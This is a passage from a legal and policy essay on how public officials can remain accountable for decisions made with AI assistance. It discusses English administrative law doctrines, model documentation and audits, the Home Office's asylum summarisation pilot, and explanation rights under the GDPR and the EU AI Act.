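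They propose that the system supply its reasons, including how much weight each carried and whether one fact cancelled another. Herbert could then tell whether he disputed the system's facts or its interpretation of them. For example, he could correct the record if it understated April's work experience, and if the system had counted her frequent moves against her, he could decide whether he agreed.

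A defender of the process-and-values view can reply that Baum and colleagues discuss moral blame and leave legal accountability aside. In Bovens's sense, an official can be accountable for a decision even if she could not have known what was wrong with it. A benefits office that wrongly refuses a claim owes the claimant an explanation and the money, whether or not the caseworker was at fault.

An official can sometimes resolve a disagreement with the system without choosing arbitrarily. Baum and colleagues concede that a track record can sometimes settle the matter, but note that one is hard to establish for tasks such as hiring. The official's values can also help. If a caseworker thinks a disability claim is probably good, the system rates it as weak, and the office's policy treats a wrongful refusal as worse than a wrongful payment, she can pay the claim and explain why. This works less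 well for Herbert, because favouring April when in doubt disadvantages another candidate.

A recommendation can also be useful without being a reason for the decision. A low rating may prompt the caseworker to reread the file and find a medical report she had overlooked. If she then refuses the claim, she does so because of the report, and she can tell the claimant what is in it.

That answer fails when the file contains nothing to find. If the system's rating is based on a pattern across thousands of past cases, and the caseworker lets it override her own assessment, she cannot say which consideration changed the result. She may also have a legal problem, because officials must disregard irrelevant considerations. *Around the Black Box* (Casale, 2021) explains that a system can reintroduce a characteristic it was never programmed to use, by relying on something correlated with it. Campaigners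 who challenged the Home Office's visa tool argued that it had used nationality as a proxy for race.

Premise 1 therefore needs amending. When a recommendation changes the outcome or settles a doubtful case, the "process" the official answers for must include the main factors behind the recommendation. She still does not need to trace each calculation. Whether she can trust a system's own account of those factors is a separate problem.

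### Where staff and systems differ

A manager can question a colleague and discipline her. An official can also put questions to many AI systems, but the answer is more output, not testimony from someone who risks her job by misleading the office. Zerilli and his co-authors are right that software needs no deterrent against laziness or malice, but having to defend her summary also gives a colleague a reason to check it and warn of its gaps. The rule for machines therefore needs a further condition, that a named person must be able to answer questions about the system and have the power to withdraw it. One advantage of software is that an office can run the same case twice with a single fact changed and compare the results, whereas a colleague would remember her first answer.

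The rule on advisers also assumes, as Boughey noted, a professional and independent public service. The assumption is even stronger in Carltona. Illingworth stresses that the Carltona doctrine involves no delegation, since the official acts as the minister's "alter ego". Bateman (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and Legality*, similarly observes that public law by default attributes legal responsibility to a human being who bears political and social responsibility. Software holds no office and owes no duty of impartiality, so it cannot stand in for the civil servant in Carltona. This does not rule out using a system's summary as material for an official's own decision, but the office then needs evidence of reliability to replace the trust that a court would place in a profession.

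A single model can repeat the same error in thousands of cases. *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government* (Butler, 2025) describes how the Home Office asked a testing company to identify cheating in English-language tests for student visas. The company's voice-recognition software flagged 97 per cent of 58,000 results as fraudulent. That rate was implausible on its face, but a caseworker who saw only a few of the files might have noticed nothing odd. The Home Office relied on the software's findings to withdraw thousands of visas.

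People can cause errors on this scale too. A mistaken paragraph in a staff manual will affect every claim it applies to. Casale is concerned with a less visible harm, in which small inaccuracies add up to a large disadvantage for one group. The law on delegation gives little guidance on this. The judges in Adams considered how serious it was to detain one man, and Butler notes that they left open how to treat slight harms spread over a population. For the rule to cover such harms, somebody must also monitor results across all cases, which an official who sees one file at a time can't do alone.

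Updates create a related difficulty. A colleague's judgement usually changes slowly, and she can say that she has changed her mind, but a supplier may replace a model overnight under the same product name. If a licensing office tested the system in March and the supplier altered it in June, the March results may be little help in judging a refusal in July. Even an unchanged model can become less reliable when the people it assesses no longer resemble those in its training data. The comparison with staff still holds, as long as the office records which version it used and tests the system again after any significant change.

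A private supplier may own some of the information an official needs, and may keep it secret. In a case that reached the Court of Appeal, Edward Bridges challenged South Wales Police over its use of automated facial recognition. The court found that the police had not done enough to meet the duty of British public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. As Casale reports, the police could not rely on the manufacturer's opinion that the product did not discriminate, and having a person in the loop was not enough to satisfy the duty. *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* makes the more general point that a public authority remains accountable when it buys a system from a company. A minister could not defend a summary whose author refused to let anyone compare it with the file, so the contract must give the office what it needs to check the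 system. If the supplier refuses and the office has no other way of checking, the comparison with human advisers fails for that product.

Value choices hidden in the system's design weaken premise 2 the most. Developers choose which errors a system should avoid, what it should predict and which past cases it should learn from. A tool that learns from claims the office refused in the past, rather than from claims later proved false, will reproduce the office's old habits. Durham Constabulary's tool for assessing the risk of reoffending was more likely to overstate risk than to understate it, according to Casale. That may be a defensible preference for a police force, but an officer who doesn't know about it will read "moderate risk" as a neutral finding.

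Staff also bring their values to their advice, but in Peko-Wallsend the High Court refused to let them silently settle a point that the law had left to the minister. If nobody with authority has approved the values in a system's design, or if the official does not know what they are, she can't answer for the values behind her decision, and the comparison fails. It would hold if the values were disclosed to her and approved by someone with authority. Butler sees an opportunity here. A senior official could never review every judgement that her staff make in a day, but she could make the few design choices that shape all of a system's outputs. He cites research suggesting that this rarely happens, and that ministers and civil servants do not specify the training data or parameters.

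### Has the official delegated the decision?

An official acts unlawfully if she gives away a power that the law requires her to exercise. Slides by Zerilli quote the legal scholar Marion Oswald's warning that staff who rely unthinkingly on an algorithm may be unlawfully delegating the decision to an outside system. In her view, they might also be "fettering" their discretion, which means applying a rule so rigidly that they no longer consider the individual case.

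Oxford Law Blogs (2017) published a more relaxed view. It compared machine learning with the physical machines that governments have long used for weighing and measuring, and concluded that officials could adopt it under existing law. The comparison is persuasive for a device that measures a quantity the law has already defined, such as a scale used to check a lorry's weight against a statutory limit. It is less persuasive for a fraud score, which combines many facts using weights that no statute has set.

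Butler doubts that the law on delegation would apply to much reliance on AI, for three reasons. The first is that courts focus on who made the final decision. In *New College London* (2013), colleges issued a confirmation to students they had accepted, and the students used it to apply for visas. The UK Supreme Court rejected the argument that the Home Secretary had delegated immigration decisions to the colleges. A confirmation was strong but not conclusive evidence, and immigration officers still refused a significant number of applicants who had one. On the same reasoning, an official who receives a risk score but still makes the final decision has probably not delegated it.

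An official who has the final say must also use it. In *Lavender* (1970), the housing minister's policy was to refuse certain applications to extract minerals unless the agriculture minister had no objection. The court held this unlawful because the agriculture minister's objection alone decided the outcome. A caseworker who refuses every claim that gets a low score from an AI system is in a similar position. But Casale thinks the rule would probably not help where the official gave some thought to the system, for instance by helping to choose its settings, even if she could not follow its reasoning.

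Courts also tend to ask whether an official may delegate a power as a whole. For AI, it might be more useful to ask which parts of the power she must keep. Butler finds an example of this approach in *Noon v Matthews* (2014), a dispute about prosecutions of punt operators on the River Cam. The High Court held that the river's conservators had to set their prosecution policy themselves, but that their river manager could decide whether to prosecute in a particular case. A court that took this approach to AI could require senior officials to choose which errors a system should avoid, while allowing others to handle individual files. Butler accepts that the line between policy and operations is hard to draw, and he has found no higher court that draws it this way.

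The third difficulty is that, under Carltona, a civil servant's endorsement of a contractor's output may satisfy the law even if the civil servant was in no position to question it. Courts let ministers share decisions widely within their departments, and they review the choice of official only for irrationality. In *R v Skinner* (1968), the Court of Appeal even held that a minister did not have to approve breath-testing equipment personally, although its accuracy mattered to every motorist. There is serious doubt about whether Carltona extends to private contractors, but a department can avoid that doubt by having a civil servant endorse the contractor's output.

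Casale is more hopeful about Carltona. She proposes that courts treat the use of machine learning as devolution, and ask how serious the decision is, how capable the system is and how much accountability the decision-maker has kept. Butler replies that judges have been reluctant to give much weight to how serious a decision is, and that Parliament may need to act instead. The courts have not settled the matter. Sales thinks administrative law is suited to scrutinising AI in government in some ways, but not yet in others. Butler also reports Sales's warning that rules made for human delegates may not apply equally to automated systems.

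For now, an AI-assisted decision will usually survive a challenge based on delegation if an official genuinely considered the case. This gives premise 4 less support than it might seem to, because courts would approve the official's part in the decision without examining whether the system's advice met the conditions they set for human advisers.

### Blame without control

An official can formally have the final say on a decision but little influence over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the nearest human operator in a complex automated system can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the reputation of the technology and the organisations behind it. Her examples included the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France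 flight 447.

Baum and colleagues mention a later accident, in which a self-driving Uber car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 while an operator sat in it to intervene in an emergency. They describe the operator as the most obvious candidate for responsibility, although not the only one. They see it as an advantage of human oversight that there is an easily identified person when many people have contributed to a harm. Elish worries that the person who is easiest to identify may have had the least control. Baum and colleagues' own epistemic condition raises a similar concern, since it would excuse an operator or a caseworker who could not have known what was going wrong.

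A benefits office could create the same problem without intending to. Suppose it sets a caseworker a target of forty claims a day and gives her an AI system's rating for each claim, without explaining the ratings. She must write a justification only when she departs from a rating, and she signs every refusal. If the ratings turn out to be wrong, the file will show that she made the decision, but it may contain nothing about the manager who set the target or the team that chose the system.

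Fair accountability therefore also requires that officials had control over what they answer for. The caseworker can answer for what she read, what she asked and how she used the time she had, but she should not have to answer alone for a threshold she did not know about or a workload she could not refuse. The senior officials who bought the system and set the terms of her work must answer for the threshold and the workload, and they can do so only if the department has recorded who made each choice.

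## What must an official find out about a system before relying on it?

A caseworker who cannot follow an AI system's calculations can still find out how often its summaries leave something out, which kinds of file it handles badly, and who tested it. To answer for her decision, she has to use this information to judge whether the system is fit for the task, because she cannot examine its reasoning. Offices choose human experts, such as surveyors, on similar evidence, because they cannot inspect an expert's thoughts either. English law already requires decision-makers to inform themselves, although the leading case is about schools rather than AI.

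### The duty to inquire

Tameside council had agreed to replace its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, with non-selective comprehensive schools. The Secretary of State for Education approved the scheme. After a local election, a new council decided to keep the grammar schools, so it had to select pupils for them before the school year began. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The Secretary of State doubted that the council could finish in time, judged its decision unreasonable, and used a statutory power to order it to carry out the original scheme.

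The House of Lords ruled against the Secretary of State in *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside* (1976). *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) explains that Lord Diplock considered whether the Secretary of State had asked himself the right question and had taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The right question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead, not whether its selection procedure was satisfactory. He knew about the teachers' threat, but he had not found out whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without the teachers.

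Later cases limit the duty. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), campaigners argued that the Justice Secretary should have consulted more widely about the reburial of Richard III, whose remains had been found in Leicester. The High Court said that it is mainly for the public authority to decide what to ask and how far to pursue it. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough, not just because another inquiry would have been sensible. The missing information must be so central that the decision is irrational without it.

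In *Balajigari* (2019), the Court of Appeal said that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is that the authority has the relevant information. A benefits officer who applies a fixed savings limit has little discretion and can check a system's arithmetic against a bank statement. A licensing officer who may refuse anyone she considers unsuitable has much more discretion, so she needs to know more about any score that affected her view of an applicant.

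The duty may also extend to systemic information that no individual file contains, such as a system's error rate. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* treats the duty as part of rationality review and examines how far existing case law bears on public bodies' collection of such information.

### Does the duty cover the system itself?

Since 5 February 2026, Article 22C of the UK's data protection regulation has given people safeguards, including the right to have a human intervene, when a significant decision about them is based solely on automated processing. This leaves a gap, because the safeguards do not apply if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision, even if AI strongly influenced the result.

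Huq argues that the Tameside duty applies to AI-assisted decisions. If a system materially influences a decision, the official should ask whether it suits the task and how reliable it is, as well as inquiring into the facts of the case. How much she must find out depends on the statute and on how heavily she relies on the system. On this view, she would need to know little about a tool that sorts documents by date, but much more about a risk score that she uses to settle doubtful claims.

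Huq reports that Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, wants a more demanding duty where AI contributes significantly to a decision and questions whether the ordinary rationality standard is enough. As one alternative, Craig suggests more searching review where AI puts fundamental rights or other important interests at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate because what an official needs to know to decide rationally already depends on the circumstances. If an official relies heavily on a system, its reliability may become central to the decision.

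The disagreement probably matters least in asylum cases, which English courts already examine with particular rigour. It could matter more to someone refused a taxi licence. Under Huq's approach, a licensing office that had asked its supplier a few sensible questions might survive a challenge even if a week of testing would have exposed a serious fault. Stricter review would let the court ask why the office had not tested the system. But a judge could adopt Huq's approach now, because it applies settled law to new facts.

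A caseworker can't run these tests alone, so her department has to run them and give her the results. An evaluation that only the technology team sees would not inform her decision, just as a minister has not considered a fact merely because someone in the department knows it. The department also needs to know about the data that goes into the system. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* warns that a public authority may struggle to defend a decision if it cannot explain where the key inputs came from or how good they were.

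### A dossier for each system

Tameside requires an official to make reasonable inquiries but does not list them. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, offers a fairly complete list for American agencies. He argues that governments need complex expertise, but that its complexity makes their decisions hard for courts, legislators and the public to understand. American law has addressed this by requiring agencies to keep a record of what they considered and why they decided as they did. Caputo would add a "Model and System Dossier" to the record whenever an agency relies on an AI system to make rules or decide cases.

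| Element | What the agency would record |
|---|---|
| Identity, scope and role | What the system is for, whether it advises or decides, which outputs people review, and whether they use their discretion in practice |
| Data provenance | Where the training data and the live data come from, and any known gaps |
| Performance | Accuracy, consistency and error rates, including differences between groups and types of case |
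| Stress testing | Attempts to make the system fail, the weaknesses found, and the reasons for going ahead despite any that remain |
| Monitoring | How the agency will notice a decline in performance, and what will trigger a review |
| Explanations | What the system can provide to explain an output, and the known limits of those explanations |
| Change log | Any retraining or change of data or processing, with reasons |
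| Governance | Who owns the system, who can authorise changes, and where staff take problems |
| Procurement | The agency's rights to audit the system and obtain data, and what the supplier keeps secret |

The amount of detail would depend on what is at stake. A system that recommends refusing disability benefits would need extensive documentation, but one that sorts incoming mail would not. Caputo does not require the system's workings to be fully explainable.

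He also proposes that agencies record how they made the value judgements in a system's settings, such as which error rates to tolerate. Otherwise, he warns, officials could present a political choice as a technical one and blame the machine for it. These records would help reveal the hidden value choices that weaken premise 2. A caseworker could read in the dossier that senior staff had chosen to flag many honest claimants in order to miss fewer false claims, and take that into account.

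One objection is that the dossier would add paperwork to a system that already has too much. Caputo accepts that this objection has force. He says the dossier will work only if the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the complexity of the AI systems, and that otherwise it will be just another layer of procedure. He expects the cost to grow more slowly because an agency can reuse one evaluation across many decisions.

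### When the model changes

An agency may test a system thoroughly and then replace or retrain it. Requiring a full public process for every adjustment would stop agencies from improving their systems, but allowing any change without notice would let them alter the rules they apply in practice. Caputo would therefore require fresh process only for a "material" change, and he gives four factors for identifying one:

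- The proportion of approvals or refusals, or their distribution across protected groups, shifts substantially. A shift above a threshold set in advance would normally count.
- Different factors now determine the system's outputs.
- The update affects some groups of people differently from others.
- The new version has a fundamentally different structure.

The second factor can matter even if overall results stay the same. In Caputo's example, retraining shifts a system from relying heavily on work history to relying on medical evidence. The system may approve as many claims as before, but claimants now need to send different evidence.

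After a material change, the agency would have to update the dossier, give notice and explain the expected effects. These steps are less demanding than the public consultation American agencies hold on new rules. But if an update changes the standard the agency actually applies, Caputo considers it an amendment to the rule and would require the usual amendment process.

English law has no general duty to consult on such changes, so the closest equivalent would be a duty to retest the system and record the results. An office could run the same set of old cases through each new version, which would reveal a shift in results fairly easily. Finding out why they had shifted would be harder. Caputo suggests comparing which parts of the model become active before and after retraining, but he accepts that current techniques give limited insight into large models.

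### Should courts rely on an audit?

Under Caputo's third proposal, "deference to audit", a court would presume that the technical parts of an agency's decision were reasonable if the agency had kept a dossier, tested and monitored its system, and obtained independent verification. A judge who can't assess the parameters of an air pollution model can still assess whether the agency validated and monitored it. Caputo prefers this to requiring agencies to translate AI outputs into conventional reasons, which he thinks would encourage post hoc rationalisation.

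A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the agency's tests had missed, but not by merely asserting that AI is untrustworthy. This seems fair to a large company with its own experts. It is harder on someone appealing alone against the loss of a benefit, because she would have to find a flaw that the auditors had missed. But the presumption covers only the technical parts of the decision, so she could still argue that the official had ignored her doctor's letter.

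The proposal depends on competent auditors. Caputo wants agencies to set up internal audit units, but he warns that these may lack independence or share the blind spots of the teams they review. He would add external government auditors and a central body to review the systems that matter most, though he acknowledges that the external auditors would need more technical capacity. In the UK, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended a statutory oversight body for AI. The government's response did not commit to creating one, according to Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*.

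Even a good audit mainly produces averages. Suppose an office tests a tool on 1,000 benefit files and finds 50 faulty summaries, an error rate of 5 per cent. If 900 of the files are typed and produce 20 of the errors, their error rate is about 2 per cent. The other 100 are handwritten and produce 30 errors, a rate of 30 per cent. The 5 per cent average would badly mislead a caseworker with a handwritten file. Caputo's dossier would help because it requires separate figures for different groups and types of case. But the caseworker can use even the 30 per cent figure only to judge how cautious to be. To find out whether a particular summary is faulty, she must compare it with the file.

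A supplier may refuse to give an auditor information. Caputo would require the agency to explain what it can't disclose and why, so that a court could decide whether to accept the secrecy or order confidential disclosure. He argues that a system too secret for anyone to evaluate should not make decisions that affect people's rights.

How much a refusal matters depends on what the supplier withholds. An office that cannot see the training data can still run its own files through the system and have experienced staff check the results. If the contract forbids testing or lets the supplier change the model without notice, officials should not rely on the system for decisions about individuals.

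### What American and Australian guidance asks for now

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the US President's executive office, issued memorandum M-25-21, which directs agencies to speed up their use of AI. Caputo reports that OMB's 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses of AI, of which 445 are "high-impact". He describes OMB's existing guidance as covering inventories, monitoring, assessment and procurement, and his dossier builds on it. The main difference is that he wants these requirements to have a basis in statute, so that people could challenge an agency in court for failing to meet them.

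The Digital Transformation Agency's *Accountability*, part of the Australian government's impact assessment tool for AI, focuses more on the person making the decision. At the design stage, it asks agencies to consider how the system will fit the official's legal discretion, how it will ensure that she considers everything the law requires, and whether she can override it. Once the system is in use, agencies should consider what she needs to know about its capacities and limitations and how it reaches a conclusion, what records to keep of her reasoning where judgement is needed, and how to test changes to the system.

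These questions resemble the conditions that courts set for human advisers. But the Australian tool tells agencies only that they "should consider" such mechanisms. An agency could consider what its caseworkers need to know and still tell them very little. Caputo's dossier would make that harder, because a court could examine what the agency had written down.

### The Home Office's asylum tools

The UK Home Office has piloted two AI tools for asylum claims, in which a wrongful refusal can return someone to persecution. One summarises the transcript of a claimant's interview. The other finds and summarises the department's information about conditions in other countries. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) explains that caseworkers spend a lot of time on both tasks. The department also had a backlog of 62,171 cases awaiting an initial decision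 at the end of September 2025.

EIN, an immigration law information service, reported that the pilots ran from May to December 2024. The summary tool saved an average of 23 minutes per case and the search tool saved 37. Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire* reports that the summary tool uses a model based on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The pilot results are therefore weak evidence of how a newer model would perform.

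Technical specialists checked every summary before caseworkers saw it. They found that 9 per cent were inaccurate or missing information, and withdrew them, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. Among users of the remaining summaries, 23 per cent said they were not fully confident in them. For the search tool, 5 per cent of users were not confident in its accuracy, but this doesn't show how often the tool was wrong.

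The specialists' checks make the other results harder to interpret, because the pilot measured time savings and decision quality using only summaries that had passed inspection. Unless specialists continue to check every summary, caseworkers will receive the kind of faulty summaries that specialists kept from them during the pilot. If they do continue, the department should subtract their time from the 23 minutes.

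Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a policy paper from a digital rights campaign group, asks how the errors were spread across nationalities and languages. The Home Office found no sign that the summary tool affected some groups differently, but acknowledged that the pilot was too small to test this fully. The department also reported that the tools did not affect the quality of decisions, apparently because caseworkers with and without them reached similar proportions of each outcome. That is a weak test, because one wrongful refusal and one wrongful grant would leave the proportions unchanged.

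These criticisms of the quality test come partly from Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion that the group commissioned from the barristers Robin Allen KC, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson and published in March 2026. They concluded that the Home Office has a "heightened" Tameside duty because of what is at stake for asylum seekers. In their view, it risks breaching that duty unless it does the following:

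- measures how often each tool produces inaccurate results;
- assesses whether the tools make decisions worse;
- assesses the risks of bias and discrimination;
- considers other ways of saving time;
- continues to monitor all of this after the tools come into use.

The barristers suggested that the department could instead rewrite its country information to make it easier to search, or use a tool that lists the paragraphs in which a claimant describes torture. Such a list could also miss a paragraph, but it would send the caseworker to the claimant's own words.

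The opinion supports Huq's later argument because it applies the duty to the accuracy of the tools themselves. But it is advice, not a judgment, and was written for a campaign group from public information. EIN reports that those who wrote the opinion think it could help asylum seekers challenge decisions made with the tools. A claimant would still have to deal with the limit in *Plantagenet Alliance*, and the Home Office could point to its pilot as evidence that it had made inquiries.

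The department maintains that the tools only assist its staff. In *Asylum*, an answer to a parliamentary question in April, Home Office minister Norris (2026) said that caseworkers cannot use the summary tool to decide a claim. In reply to an earlier information request, the department said that caseworkers must still review the full transcript. But it has refused to disclose the instructions given to the summary tool, citing cyber security, and declined to identify the sources of the training data because the information belonged to the companies that created it.

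Public sources differ on whether the summary tool is in use. The barristers understood it was due to start in January 2026, but according to the answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the Home Office had not yet rolled it out. The search tool has been in use since at least November 2025. In June 2026, Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) called for an independent investigation by the Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, an entry for the tools in the government's register of algorithms, and comprehensive guidance for caseworkers before any future deployment.

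### Would the summary be acceptable from a colleague?

Under McQueen, a decision-maker may rely on a summary alone only if it is accurate and complete in its essentials. The Home Office's own specialists found that about one summary in eleven fell short. Nobody has published a comparable figure for summaries written by caseworkers, so the tool may be no worse than a person. But a manager who knew a colleague made mistakes this often would check her work or ask her to cite a source for each statement.

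Omissions are the more serious risk, because a caseworker who reads only the summary can't see what it left out. The barristers cite research showing that language models can neglect the middle of a long text and struggle with ambiguity and implied meaning. Models may also be less accurate about cultures that English-language texts rarely describe. An asylum interview can be long, and a claimant may only hint at the most important facts. The law requires caseworkers to consider everything material to the claim, and the barristers argue that the caseworker, not just the tool, must take each material fact into account.

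The summary tool does better on the condition that the person with the power to decide must also exercise the judgement. Based on what they knew of its use, the barristers did not think caseworkers were delegating their decisions or giving up their independent judgement. A named caseworker can also answer for the decision, but she can hardly answer for the tool's instructions, which she did not write, so someone more senior must answer for those.

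A faulty summary is much less dangerous if caseworkers read the whole transcript, as the Home Office says they must. The barristers doubt that they will, because it is hard to see how the tool could save time if they did. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since a caseworker who has read the transcript might still use the summary to find passages in it when writing the decision. The barristers want an audit trail to show that caseworkers have considered the original material. It could also help to establish where the 23 minutes came from.

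Unlike the departmental brief in McQueen, the summaries in the pilot had no references showing where in the source material the information came from. The designers left them out to keep the pilot technically simple, and the Home Office said it could reconsider this. References would let a caseworker check what a summary includes, but she would still have to read the transcript to find out what it omits.

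## What must the affected person be told?

An official can use a system's error rates to decide how far to trust it, but they mean little to someone whose claim the official has refused. That person needs to know why the claim failed and whether it is worth challenging. The right to an explanation depends on the country, the kind of decision and, in some places, how much of the decision the official made personally. The rules also differ on whether an explanation must cover only the process, or also the values behind the decision and, to some extent, how the system works.

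### Reasons in English law

English law has no general duty to give reasons, but the exceptions cover many decisions that officials now make with AI. A duty can arise from statute or fairness, and Sales also mentioned decisions that resemble a judge's, for which courts usually imply one. Welfare claimants mostly rely on legislation. For universal credit and some other benefits, 2013 regulations let claimants ask for a written statement of reasons if the decision notice did not include one.

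The leading case on fairness is *Doody* (1993), which concerned prisoners serving mandatory life sentences. The Home Secretary set the minimum period each prisoner had to serve as punishment, after judges had recommended one. He did not tell the prisoners what the judges had recommended or why he had chosen the period he did. The House of Lords held that he had to give reasons and show "how his mind is working". Without reasons, a prisoner could not tell whether the Home Secretary had made an error that a court could correct.

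Under *Doody*, the Home Secretary also had to tell a prisoner, before the prisoner made representations, what period the judges had recommended and the gist of any other relevant opinion they had expressed. If the Home Secretary departed from their recommendation, he had to explain why. He did not have to find out how the judges had arrived at their figure. By analogy, a claimant could ask for an AI system's recommendation and the main grounds for it, but not for its calculations. The analogy has limits, because the prisoners' liberty was at stake and the advisers were judges.

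*Institute of Dental Surgery*, decided the same year, went the other way. A panel of academics had given the institute a lower research rating than it expected, which reduced its public funding. The High Court held that the funding council did not have to explain a purely academic judgement. A department might try to defend an unexplained AI score in the same way, as a specialist assessment that is hard to give reasons for. That defence would be weak for a benefits office, because its caseworker has to apply a legal test to facts and can explain how she did so.

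Where the law requires reasons, they can be brief. In *South Bucks v Porter* (2004), a planning case that courts have applied more widely, Lord Brown said that reasons must let the reader understand why the decision-maker decided as they did and what they concluded on the main disputed issues. If a claimant reports needing help every day and a therapist says twice a week, the official must say whose account she preferred. The official mostly has to explain how she reached the decision. She must also explain the values behind it if she had to choose between competing considerations, but she has to explain how the AI system works only if its output settled a disputed issue.

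Courts resist reasons that an official composes after someone challenges her decision, because even an honest official may shape them to meet the challenge. If she had to give reasons when she decided, she normally can't change or expand them later, particularly if no record from the time supports the new version. Courts are more flexible if she gave no reasons at the time. They have sometimes considered an explanation in later correspondence, and they may refuse to quash a decision if adequate reasons arrived before the hearing.

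Sales thought that courts should in principle be more willing to accept reasons given after an automated decision, since a system that had to give reasons with each decision might lose much of its speed. He added that judges should examine such reasons carefully, especially when the official accountable for the system cannot explain its output herself. An official who made a decision with the help of AI has less claim to this leniency, because she could have recorded her reasons at the time.

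### When a score counts as the decision

EU law deals with explanations through data protection. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, legislation authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When an organisation makes such a decision, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

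This appears to exclude any decision that a person signs. The CJEU (2023), the EU's highest court, limited that exclusion in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA gave her her score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

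The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The judges were also concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not do so because it generally lacked the information.

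A benefits office that buys risk scores from a contractor could be in the bank's position. If its caseworkers refuse nearly everyone with a low score, the contractor may be making automated decisions, even though a named official signs every letter. The contractor would then need a legal basis for those decisions and would owe the claimants an explanation. It is less clear whether the same duties apply when an office produces the score itself, because the court's argument about the gap depended on three parties being involved.

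The court also did not say how heavily someone must rely on a score before it becomes a decision. A commentary published by Verfassungsblog (2023) described the classification of the score as the least clear part of the case, and noted that the judges relied on the German court's description of how lenders behaved. In a dispute with a benefits office, figures on how often caseworkers depart from the score would therefore be important evidence.

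### The procedure and principles actually applied

The CJEU explained what "meaningful information" must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had rated her not creditworthy. She asked the credit agency to explain, and it disclosed a score that suggested her credit was very good and said it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. An Austrian court found this inadequate. When the agency supplied nothing more, another court asked an expert what the customer should receive.

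The expert's list included the customer's data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have had to list the scores it had produced by the same rule for six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

The CJEU instead held that the customer had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She had to be able to understand which of her data the agency had used and how they led to the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise or easy to understand. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. It also held that the complexity of the processing did not excuse the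 agency from explaining it.

This comes close to the amended version of premise 1, which requires the official to be able to give the main factors behind a recommendation that affected the outcome, but not to trace each calculation. But "procedure" here means the system's procedure, not the official's, so a caseworker could not satisfy the judgment only by describing how she had read the file. The court did not require the agency to justify its values, so a customer might learn that a higher income would have helped her without learning why the agency preferred turning away reliable payers to accepting a few unreliable ones.

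The judgment also requires an organisation that wants to withhold a trade secret to show the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much to disclose. It held that EU law did not allow an Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. A department therefore can't refuse access simply by citing a confidentiality clause in its supplier's contract.

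All this concerns decisions that Article 22 covers. If an official considered a rating, gave it modest weight and reached her own view, the judgment may not give the claimant a right to an explanation of the rating.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems, even if the decision is not solely automated. According to RGPD's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, which reproduces the text, a person can ask the organisation to explain clearly what part the system played and what "the main elements of the decision" were. This right applies only if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person and she believes it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights.

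Article 86 fits the argument that officials can answer for process and values better than any other EU provision. It requires an explanation of the system's role, which is part of the process, and of the main elements of the decision, which should include the facts and considerations that determined it. It doesn't mention the model's logic. An official could probably satisfy it by explaining that the system had summarised the medical evidence, that she had checked the summary against two reports, and that one of the reports had persuaded her. If the rating had persuaded her, she would have to explain that too.

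Shortly before the Act's adoption, AlgoSoc asked what the new right would add if the GDPR already contained one, and argued that it could still be useful. One good reason to agree is that the new right covers decisions with a person in the loop. The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. On that view, telling someone that "AI supported our assessment" would not be enough.

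The right under Article 86 depends on a list of high-risk uses. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act, shows that the list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, and systems that help them examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits. The list has no general entry for licences. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives tools that assess applicants for public permits and licences as an example of where bias can occur outside the high-risk category. Someone refused a taxi licence may therefore not have this right, although she could lose her livelihood.

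### What the 2026 amendments postponed

The Omnibus, which amended the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the delay to the rules on stand-alone high-risk systems the most consequential change. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027. Lawmakers said that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which made compliance harder than they had expected.

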